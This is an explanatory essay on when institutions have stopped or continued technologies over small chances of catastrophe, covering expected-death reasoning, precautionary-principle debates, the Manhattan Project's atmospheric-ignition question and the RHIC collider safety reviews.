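# When institutions have halted a technology over a small chance of catastrophe

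## What counts as halting a technology over a small chance of catastrophe?

Since the 1940s, scientists, engineers and outside critics have warned several times that a new technology had a small chance of causing a very large or even global disaster. The technologies include the first atomic bomb, particle colliders, gene splicing, research that makes viruses more dangerous and, most recently, artificial intelligence. In each case, a laboratory, funder, government agency, company or court could have stopped the work. Some did, while others studied the danger and let the work continue, at times over the objections of people who knew the technology well. Comparing these decisions requires fixed definitions, because different kinds of danger, and different kinds of stop, are easy to confuse.

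### Measuring the danger

A catastrophe here means harm ranging from many thousands of deaths to human extinction. This covers both a laboratory leak that kills fifty thousand people and an experiment that destroys the planet, so it matters in each case how much harm people feared.

Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment, and its safety panel estimates a one-in-a-million chance that the experiment kills everyone on Earth. Multiplying that probability by eight billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths. Almost certainly nobody would die, but the expected number of deaths lets us compare a remote disaster with ordinary hazards. We can then ask whether the laboratory would get permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 8,000 people.

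The physicist Adrian Kent defends that comparison in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He starts from two standard premises of risk analysis: losing many lives is at least as bad for society, per life, as losing one, and a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same average size. Together they make the experiment at least as bad as the certain death of 8,000 people. The expected number of deaths is therefore a minimum measure of the harm. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Kent would count them, though he concedes that this is controversial. When he applied the measure to published assurances about colliders, they looked much less comforting.

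A risk bound is a figure that the probability of disaster should not exceed, not an estimate of that probability. For example, a panel might have no way to estimate the chance that an experiment causes disaster, but be able to show that similar events have happened many times in nature, and that signs of trouble would be visible by now if the danger were greater than one in a million. The true probability could still be zero. Kent's rule is to assume the worst case, that the probability equals the bound, and ask whether one would still go ahead. If not, other arguments are needed in addition to the bound.

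Estimates and bounds share a weakness. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, and the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the report is right. In a worked example from Ord and colleagues, that chance is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report has a critical flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the report's own figure. Expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000. Neither one-in-a-thousand figure is a measurement, though Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing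 which estimates that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. The correction hardly matters for common risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

### Four outcomes

A lasting halt is a stop after which the work has not resumed. A pause is a stop that is set to end on a certain date or when a condition is met, such as the adoption of new safety rules. An institution proceeded after review if it studied the danger, judged it acceptable and went ahead. It overrode dissent if it went ahead after qualified people had warned against it. Some decisions fit both of the last two descriptions, because some qualified critics may still object after a formal study.

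A pause and a lasting halt can look identical on the day they begin. But an institution that pauses loses only time, while one that halts for good gives up the technology and whatever good it would have done. A readiness to pause is therefore only weak evidence of a readiness to give something up. Biologists paused certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and later resumed them. Counting that episode as a lasting halt would overstate how readily institutions abandon a technology, but leaving it out would miss that scientists stopped at all. When work resumes after a pause, the danger returns, and much then depends on whether protections were put in place in the meantime.

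A pause becomes a lasting halt in practice if the condition for ending it is never met, and work can restart decades after a stop that everyone thought was final.

### Which cases qualify

A case qualifies if someone warned beforehand that the work could cause a catastrophe, and if an institution had the power to stop it. The person giving the warning must have had training or a position that gave others a reason to listen, as an engineer has on her own project. The danger need not have been real. A fear that later calculations dispelled still tested the institution, which had to respond before it knew the answer. Warnings that never reached anyone able to act on them don't count, because they don't show whether an institution was willing to stop.

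These conditions exclude many of the best-known bans, including those on leaded petrol and on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. Those bans show how institutions respond once there is harm to measure, when the argument is about proof, cost and delay. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) call measures against a scientifically established hazard "prevention" and measures taken before the evidence is conclusive "precaution". Asbestos, an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, shows the danger of waiting for proof. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Regulators could at least act for the people not yet exposed, but they would have no such chance after an extinction.

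The border between precaution and prevention is not perfectly sharp. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, dates the signal for action on CFCs to 1974. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased them out, came in 1987, after researchers had measured the loss of ozone over Antarctica. Action on CFCs was therefore precautionary at first but had become closer to prevention by the time of the treaty. Leaded petrol, which a later volume includes among its lessons from health hazards, is a plainer example of prevention.

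### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a case for heeding a warning before any injury has occurred. Price thinks the principle is obvious but that people forget it because it lacks a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He proposes "big bang, low bar" as the slogan.

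Price takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas in which the burden of proof falls on the side whose error would do more damage. Emergency rooms treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks, because sending home one real case would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing a warning of catastrophe could lead to billions of deaths, while wrongly heeding one would waste money and time and perhaps prevent some useful research. Price concludes that the burden falls on those who would dismiss the warning, and that the confidence they need rises with the stakes. Being 99% sure that a warning of extinction is mistaken would not be nearly enough, because the remaining 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

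Price offers rules of thumb for new hazards, which lack the checklists that familiar ones have: listen to people with relevant expertise, expect them to bring unwelcome news, and be wary when those whose interests are at stake attack them for it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, argued that it was too cold to launch, and the company at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded with seven people aboard. NASA's own managers and engineers gave very different estimates of the odds of such a loss. The launch is a clear case of overriding dissent, though seven deaths fall far short of a catastrophe in the sense used here.

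Price wrote the paper in response to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering and called for attention to present harms instead. He takes no side on how likely an AI catastrophe is. He objects that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss leading researchers with such certainty.

It is much less clear how low the bar should be. Price and Kent agree that it should be low, but their numbers differ by a factor of hundreds. Price suggests using the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. But a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 800 expected deaths. Kent would call a risk negligible only if expected deaths were well below one, which at today's population means a probability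 far below one in eight billion. Acceptable and negligible are different standards, though, and a large enough benefit might justify the gap.

The principle also sets a threshold for taking a warning seriously, which requires less than stopping. An institution that investigates a danger honestly and then goes ahead may have done everything the principle requires. Justifying a halt takes further premises about what would be lost by stopping and whether more study could settle the matter.

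### Could any speculation then stop anything?

If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, it seems that anyone can win an argument by inventing higher stakes. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in ten quadrillion, so the expected return is 100 happy days for the one he gives up. He can't fault the arithmetic and hands over the wallet. The same reasoning would let a stranger close down a laboratory by threatening a large enough harm, even if the threat was almost certainly false.

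Regulators have faced a more ordinary version of this problem. Almost any activity carries some chance of serious harm, so a strict rule of precaution would seem to forbid almost everything. Sandin and colleagues report that the Swedish fishermen's association expected such a rule to ban all fishing. The rule would forbid inaction too, since even staying at home might start a war through an unlikely chain of events. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded that strong versions of the precautionary principle paralyse decisions. The usual reply, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom evenly balanced.

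Price answers the mugging objection in two ways. He says that any practical response must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. The second answer exempts AI from the objection, but not a danger with odds of one in a billion. The first applies more widely, since the mugger has no credentials and describes no mechanism, though experts can also speculate.

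The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes two tests for judging a warning about a mere possibility. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, an article on nanotechnology, Hansson (2005) accepts that people can construct an unlimited number of such warnings, but argues that some still deserve attention. If a visitor to an arms factory is about to fire a newly finished pistol at his own head for fun, he should heed a warning that it might be loaded, even though he has no reason to think it is. Under the test of alternative effects, a warning fails if the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. Tiny drug-carrying devices might turn out to be toxic after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. Under the test of alternative causes, a warning fails if the feared outcome is just as plausible without the action.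 Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any useful invention, so this is no reason to stop nanotechnology in particular. A warning that a specific experiment could set off a runaway reaction easily passes the test of alternative causes. Whether it passes the test of alternative effects depends on what the experiment might achieve.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a related objection to arguments about the far future. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on the blog Reflective Altruism, he calls the invention of high-stakes possibilities "the naming game" and notes that probabilities can shrink as fast as stakes can grow. He would give odds below 10^-100 to a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Richard Yetter Chappell, whose reasoning Thorstad was criticising, replied under the post that people reasonably differ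 over which claims are initially implausible, and that neither side can treat its starting point as the default. The formula from Ord and colleagues helps to locate the disagreement. Even if Thorstad's case against the carols had a flaw, that future would remain absurdly unlikely, whereas a flaw in the safety argument for a poorly understood virus or physical process could leave a real chance of disaster.

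Sandin and colleagues would ask for specific evidence of a hazard, though not proof, and would let regulators ignore probabilities below a set threshold. One advantage is that regulators wouldn't have to estimate the probability, because a risk bound can show that it is below the threshold. Choosing the threshold is the hard part. Those that Thorstad lists range from about one in 100,000, which he attributes to the Marquis de Condorcet, to 5 in 10^16, from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Condorcet's threshold would let the laboratory ignore the one-in-a-million risk from its experiment, even though the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle. These results illustrate how hard it is to reconcile precaution with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks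 and ordinary goods. A formula seems unlikely to replace institutional judgement here.

Kent responded to the fear that progress would stop by noting that British rules on nuclear waste already dealt with risks of around one in a million a year. He saw no sign that stricter limits on catastrophic risks would halt ordinary life, and said they could be revised if they did. He accepted that some interesting experiments would happen late or never.

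Some evidence exists on how often precautions are taken against false alarms, but little of it bears on catastrophes. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, observe that most of the European Environment Agency's case histories describe early warnings that nobody acted on. A collection about late lessons would be expected to contain such cases, so it cannot show how common false alarms are. An earlier review by Hansen and others examined 88 cases and found only four false alarms. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt but objected that the review's criteria counted many highly uncertain risks as real. Such a count would be even harder to interpret for a one-in-a-million catastrophe, because the disaster would almost certainly not occur even if the warning were sound.

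## Did the Manhattan Project weigh the chance of igniting the atmosphere?

The earliest warning of this kind that Kent could find came from inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Some of its physicists feared that a bomb might heat the air enough to start nuclear reactions that would spread around the planet and kill everything on it. Good physicists calculated whether the reactions could spread and concluded that they would not, and the project went ahead and exploded a bomb in July 1945. The project weighed the danger in that sense, but it is much less certain that anyone weighed a probability of extinction against the value of the bomb.

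### Teller's question

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The group had become interested in a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of a fission explosion to fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller asked whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen in the air.

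Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, whose transcript Horgan later published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called igniting the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller accepted this very quickly, and that Oppenheimer did when he returned. In an earlier interview quoted in Nautilus, Bethe said he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and would not have troubled Compton with it.

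Compton was on holiday in Michigan. He met Oppenheimer at the station and drove him to a house on Otsego Lake. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, drawing on Compton's memoir *Atomic Quest*, that the two men believed experiments would be necessary to confirm that no runaway reaction could occur. Bethe's recollection and Wiescher and Langanke's account both point to a meeting in 1942. Nautilus puts it in July 1943 and has Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, which did not yet exist in 1942. In recordings for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate site, so the warning may have helped the project to grow.

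### Why the air does not burn

Konopinski took up the problem at Los Alamos. In 1946 he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a classified report, LA-602. A fire spreads only if it heats its surroundings faster than the heat escapes, and the same condition applies to nuclear reactions in air.

Nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another. Two nitrogen nuclei have seven protons each, so they repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance, and they fuse readily only in extremely violent collisions. When they do fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The rate at which the hot air gains energy, per nucleus, is proportional to

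N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume and Q is the energy from one reaction. The cross-section σ is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed, and the brackets mark an average over the speeds in the hot gas.

The hot region also loses energy through X-rays. The new particles pass energy to the surrounding nuclei and electrons, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so they carry energy out of the region. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". If this ratio is above 1, the region cools and the reaction dies out.

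Nobody had measured the reaction cross section, σ, for two nitrogen nuclei, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they credited every reaction with the full 17.7 MeV, and in one version of the calculation they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, whatever their speed. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, which the physicists called "disquieting" in a passage Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

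Physicists often state temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, at which nitrogen nuclei have little chance of fusing. In LA-602, Konopinski and his colleagues estimated that reaching the dangerous temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the volume of a cube ten metres on a side. Even then, a fireball that large would lose extra energy, because X-rays on their way out would collide with hot electrons and carry off some of the electrons' energy.

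The abstract of LA-602 describes a chain reaction in air as impossible once this extra loss is included, but the report's conclusion is less confident. The three physicists found it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction would spread. They left open a "distant probability" that some more complicated form of burning could sustain itself, and called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination.

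Wartime experiments had tested only one side of the ratio, the rate at which a fireball would lose energy. Wiescher describes secret work with a particle accelerator at the University of Notre Dame that confirmed Compton's estimate of that rate. There were no data on the rate of nitrogen fusion when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that nobody could yet have called ignition impossible. In the 1950s Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction, though for security reasons nobody told them directly why the figures mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Early testers "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", Wiescher told Advanced Science News in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024),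 though he added that the models had turned out to be pretty good.

It is unclear how much of the 1946 argument existed before Trinity. Bethe maintained that Konopinski's calculations had settled the matter by then. The project's official historian, David Hawkins, wrote in 1947 that "science and common sense" had ruled out ignition. But in October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions had then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to stress the contrast.

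Nearly all the remaining risk lay in a possible flaw in the calculation. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, would have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major error. He doubts that the project met that standard, since Los Alamos later badly miscalculated the yield of its 1954 Castle Bravo test. That miscalculation is a good reason to distrust expert confidence in general, but most errors would not have mattered here. If the true fusion rate had been double the estimate, it would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, but that factor applies at temperatures tens of thousands of times higher than the bomb produced in the air. Any danger would have required a mechanism that nobody had thought of.

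### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from a Sunday newspaper supplement. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article in *The American Weekly* based on a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if calculation had proved the chance of vaporizing the earth to be more than "approximately three in one million". The figures came out slightly lower, according to Buck, and the project continued. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is a slip.)

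The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing more than 20,000 people a day on average. Judged by expected deaths, someone who believed the bomb would end the war one day sooner could have defended the risk. But that measure counts only people alive at the time, and most of them had no say in the decision.

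Bethe rejected the figure whenever it came up. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When Kent asked him through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe shifted the blame from Buck, suggesting that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

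Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced the number, and LA-602 contains no probability from which to derive it. He still infers that Compton said it and regarded such a risk as roughly the limit of what was acceptable. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the article, although it portrayed him as having gambled with humanity's future.

Silence is rather weak evidence. Compton died in 1962, and Kent himself observes that the article caused no controversy, so there may have been little pressure to respond. Nautilus doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The article also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery "than to run the chance" of ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting a chance of three in a million. On the other hand,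 Teller told Web of Stories that later work had raised the scientists' assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". Figures near one in a million may have circulated informally during the war, or Teller may only have been using a figure of speech.

My reading of this would be that Compton probably gave Buck some such number.

This does not show that anyone set a threshold during the war or compared a calculated probability with one. Bethe and Kent can both be right, since Bethe was talking about whether the air could ignite and Kent about Compton's willingness to take a risk. Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations. If Compton still believed there was a small chance of disaster and let the work continue, he accepted what he thought was a real risk, although there was none.

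Bethe also dismissed the risk more firmly over the years. Soon after the war, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as TIME reported. In the March 1946 *Bulletin*, he called the public's concern "very well taken" (Bethe, 1946). Three decades later, after the Oak Ridge measurements, he called ignition "simply impossible".

### Who decided, and who knew

In Ord's account, the warning went from Teller to Oppenheimer to Compton and no higher. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the people checking the danger also wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, or asked a separate group of its own physicists to analyse the problem from scratch. Neither would have breached secrecy. He also questions whether one nation, let alone a handful of scientists,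 had any right to decide for the rest of humanity that the checking was thorough enough.

Senators could ask about the risk of igniting the atmosphere only after the war. In testimony that Ptak (2019) quotes, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, replied that his best advisers were "not a bit worried" and that the next generation could do the worrying. TIME's *Science: No Explanation Needed* quotes him as adding that if the world did blow up, "we won't have to explain that one". Before the Trinity test, Fermi had jokingly offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe put down to a wish to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that morning that the bomb would fizzle.

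According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer decided that they had to continue the work while others tried to quantify the risk. *The atomic bomb* (2026) dates the project's formal start to August 1942 and Groves's appointment to September, so the programme was expanding just after Teller raised the concern. Continuing was reasonable then, because nobody would have a bomb to explode for another three years. A halt would have mattered at the Trinity test, but neither Bethe nor Teller recalled anyone asking to postpone it because of the risk.

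Fear of a German bomb drove the early decisions. Ord quotes Otto Frisch, whose 1940 memorandum with Rudolf Peierls started the British programme, as saying he did not drop the idea because there was a war on and some German scientists had very probably thought of it too. The same fear weakened the case for stopping over the risk of ignition. If Teller had been right, a German test could have ignited the atmosphere too, so abandoning the American project would not have removed the danger. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity, so the race explains the decision to continue in 1942 much better than the decision to go ahead with the test.

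The German leadership heard a similar warning, about a fission reaction that might never stop. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not rule it out, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the prospect of turning the earth into a glowing star. But according to Nautilus, the Germans never pursued a bomb with much conviction because their scientists doubted they could deliver one in time to affect the war, so this was not a halt over a catastrophic risk.

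Before the American underwater tests of 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe, worried that the sea might ignite. Bridgman, who would win a Nobel Prize that year, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a disaster looked very weak to an outsider. He also feared a public backlash against science if the safety argument later proved flimsy. The letter reached Groves, and the tests took place that summer. Wiescher quotes the admiral in command assuring the public that the bomb would not turn the oceans to gas.

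### Dissent on other grounds

No qualified scientist still argued that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because Teller, who had raised the alarm, helped write the case that it would not. Some of the government's own scientists also objected to the risk of an arms race and to the use of the bomb on cities. No calculation could settle those objections, and the government went ahead despite them.

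The physicist Niels Bohr wanted to bring the Soviet Union in as a partner before the bomb was finished, hoping to avoid an arms race. According to Ord, Bohr interested Roosevelt in the idea, but Churchill blocked it. Ord thinks the plan would have had little downside, since Soviet spies already had the secrets.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could hardly influence anyone.

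In June 1945 seven scientists at Compton's Chicago laboratory, with James Franck as chairman, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust and set off a nuclear arms race. Their Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Franck took it to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Compton sent a covering note objecting that the report neglected the lives the bomb might save. Days later a scientific panel of Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence said they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

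Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, tried to reach the president directly. His petition of 17 July, with 70 signatures, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed surrender terms, and to consider the responsibility of opening an age of such destruction. It went through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August. Truman almost certainly had not seen it when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later.

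## How did physicists decide that particle colliders were safe to run?

The fear that an experiment might destroy the planet returned with machines that smash atomic nuclei together. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island had to address it publicly before starting the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000, as did CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, before starting the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Their physicists argued that known physics made a disaster almost impossible, and that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Both laboratories proceeded after review. They were very probably right, but some of the upper limits on risk that reviewers first offered as reassurance were high enough to allow for a great many expected deaths.

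Physicists at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California had faced a similar worry in the 1970s, when they began colliding nuclei in an accelerator called the Bevalac. Theorists had suggested that such collisions might form abnormally dense nuclear matter, and someone at a conference asked what would happen if it could grow. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recounts that a committee of seven met in January 1978, when experiments with light nuclei had been running for some years. After a day and a half, it unanimously agreed that the Bevalac would not produce such matter, partly because cosmic rays had struck the Moon without destroying it. The committee wrote a one-page report, but the laboratory director's office could not find a copy when Kapusta asked for one.

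Brookhaven's review began with letters to a magazine. After *Scientific American* described RHIC in March 1999, a reader named Walter Wagner asked whether the collider was certain not to make a small black hole. The theorist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. But he mentioned another possibility, lumps of a hypothetical substance called strange matter, and compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He thought that disaster implausible too, but Johnson observes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that Wilczek's attempt to calm one fear had started another. In July *The Sunday Times* published the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to review the danger. They finished by the end of September, according to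 *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

### What might go wrong in a collision

Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered black holes, a collapse of empty space and strange matter. They first explained that producing anything exotic requires packing energy into a tiny space. RHIC's collisions would involve more total energy than those at any earlier accelerator, but far less than a batter hitting a fastball. According to Kapusta, a black hole made from the energy of two colliding gold nuclei would have a radius of 10^-34 femtometres, compared with 7 femtometres for a single gold nucleus.

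Empty space might be unstable. If it could settle into a state of lower energy, a violent enough collision might trigger the change, and a bubble of the new vacuum would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many cosmic-ray collisions had taken place close enough, and long enough ago, for such a bubble to have reached us. Busza and colleagues later updated the count to about 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. Even after allowing for the rarity of gold in cosmic rays, they put the chance that RHIC would trigger the change below 2 × 10^-26.

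Strange matter took up most of the review. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, heavier kind, and some theorists think it might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of it, called a strangelet, would be dangerous if it were negatively charged, because it would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then attract another. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that a strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it had grown to about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually leave a ball of strange matter roughly 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would gather a cloud of electrons, as an ordinary nucleus does, and stay where it was.

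For RHIC to destroy the Earth in this way, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, last long enough in very small lumps, form in the collisions and carry a negative charge. Busza and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. Nobody had ever found strange matter. Surface effects should make small lumps fall apart, and the collisions were too hot for them to form. Strange quarks are heavier than the other kinds in such matter, so there should be slightly fewer of them, which would leave a positive charge. But physicists cannot reliably calculate how quarks behave in strange matter, so the panel also looked for evidence in nature.

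### The Moon and the supernovae

Cosmic rays include iron nuclei, which strike the iron in the Moon's soil directly because the Moon has no atmosphere. Busza and colleagues estimated that about 10^28 iron collisions of a relevant energy had occurred there over the Moon's lifetime. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years. If RHIC were going to make even one dangerous strangelet, collisions on the Moon should already have made about 10^17.

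Dar and colleagues found a gap in this argument. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so the debris can be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the debris keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up before it could stop. If collisions produced strangelets only at rest relative to the collision's center of mass, RHIC could be dangerous even though the Moon has survived.

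They therefore turned to the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet nearly head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions that resemble supernovae. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae every thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if a new type had added half as many again. That limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to less than 10^-19 per collision, and over RHIC's planned life the bound on disaster is

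10^-19 × (2 × 10^10 collisions a year) × 10 years = 2 × 10^-8

or one in 50 million. For a slower disaster, in which the Earth might last up to a billion years, Dar and colleagues allowed a bound a hundred times weaker.

In the revised version of their review, in 2000, Busza and colleagues used the Moon to derive several bounds on the risk. These ranged from one in 50 billion to one in 100,000, and were weaker the more closely the lunar collisions had to resemble RHIC's. The panel took the strongest bound most seriously because its members believed that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was a fair substitute for gold. If the lunar collisions had to involve gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy, the Moon gave no bound.

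### Multiplying by six billion

Kent asked what it would mean if the risk were as high as these bounds allowed. The table multiplies each bound by the world population at the time, about six billion.

| Evidence | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron collisions at lower energies | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| Supernovae (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
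| Moon, gold hitting iron at lower energies | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron collisions at RHIC's energy | 10^-5 | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy | none | no limit |

Most people ignore a one-in-50-million risk to themselves, which Kent compares to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But he thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, the number he got by multiplying the bound by the world's population. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that this multiplication was "absurd". He would have been right if Kent had offered 120 as a forecast, but Kent was asking whether the bound alone was good enough, as both groups had originally suggested it was.

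Both groups had also misread their own figures. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but at the bound of 2 × 10^-9 a year, one catastrophe would be expected in that time. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that bounds as weak as about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed that the confusion arose because the Moon's survival is very good evidence against a large risk of disaster at RHIC but almost none against a risk of one in 10,000. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon should have received at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would be at most e^-10,000, which is effectively zero. If the chance of disaster is only one in 10,000, the Moon should have received about one, and its chance of surviving would be about e^-1,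 or 37%.

After Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring descriptions. In the revised version, they said they were not trying to decide what level of risk is acceptable. They also conceded that the supernova argument might not rule out a strangelet that lasted long enough to be dangerous at RHIC but decayed in space before a star could form around it. They admitted that, with enough unlucky assumptions, no purely empirical bound was completely satisfactory.

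Kent considered this an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. As he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC based partly on the first version. He knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to tell the public that the safety argument had changed, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. A second application would probably have succeeded, since the panel still considered RHIC safe, but officials had approved the machine based on a description of the evidence that the panel no longer endorsed.

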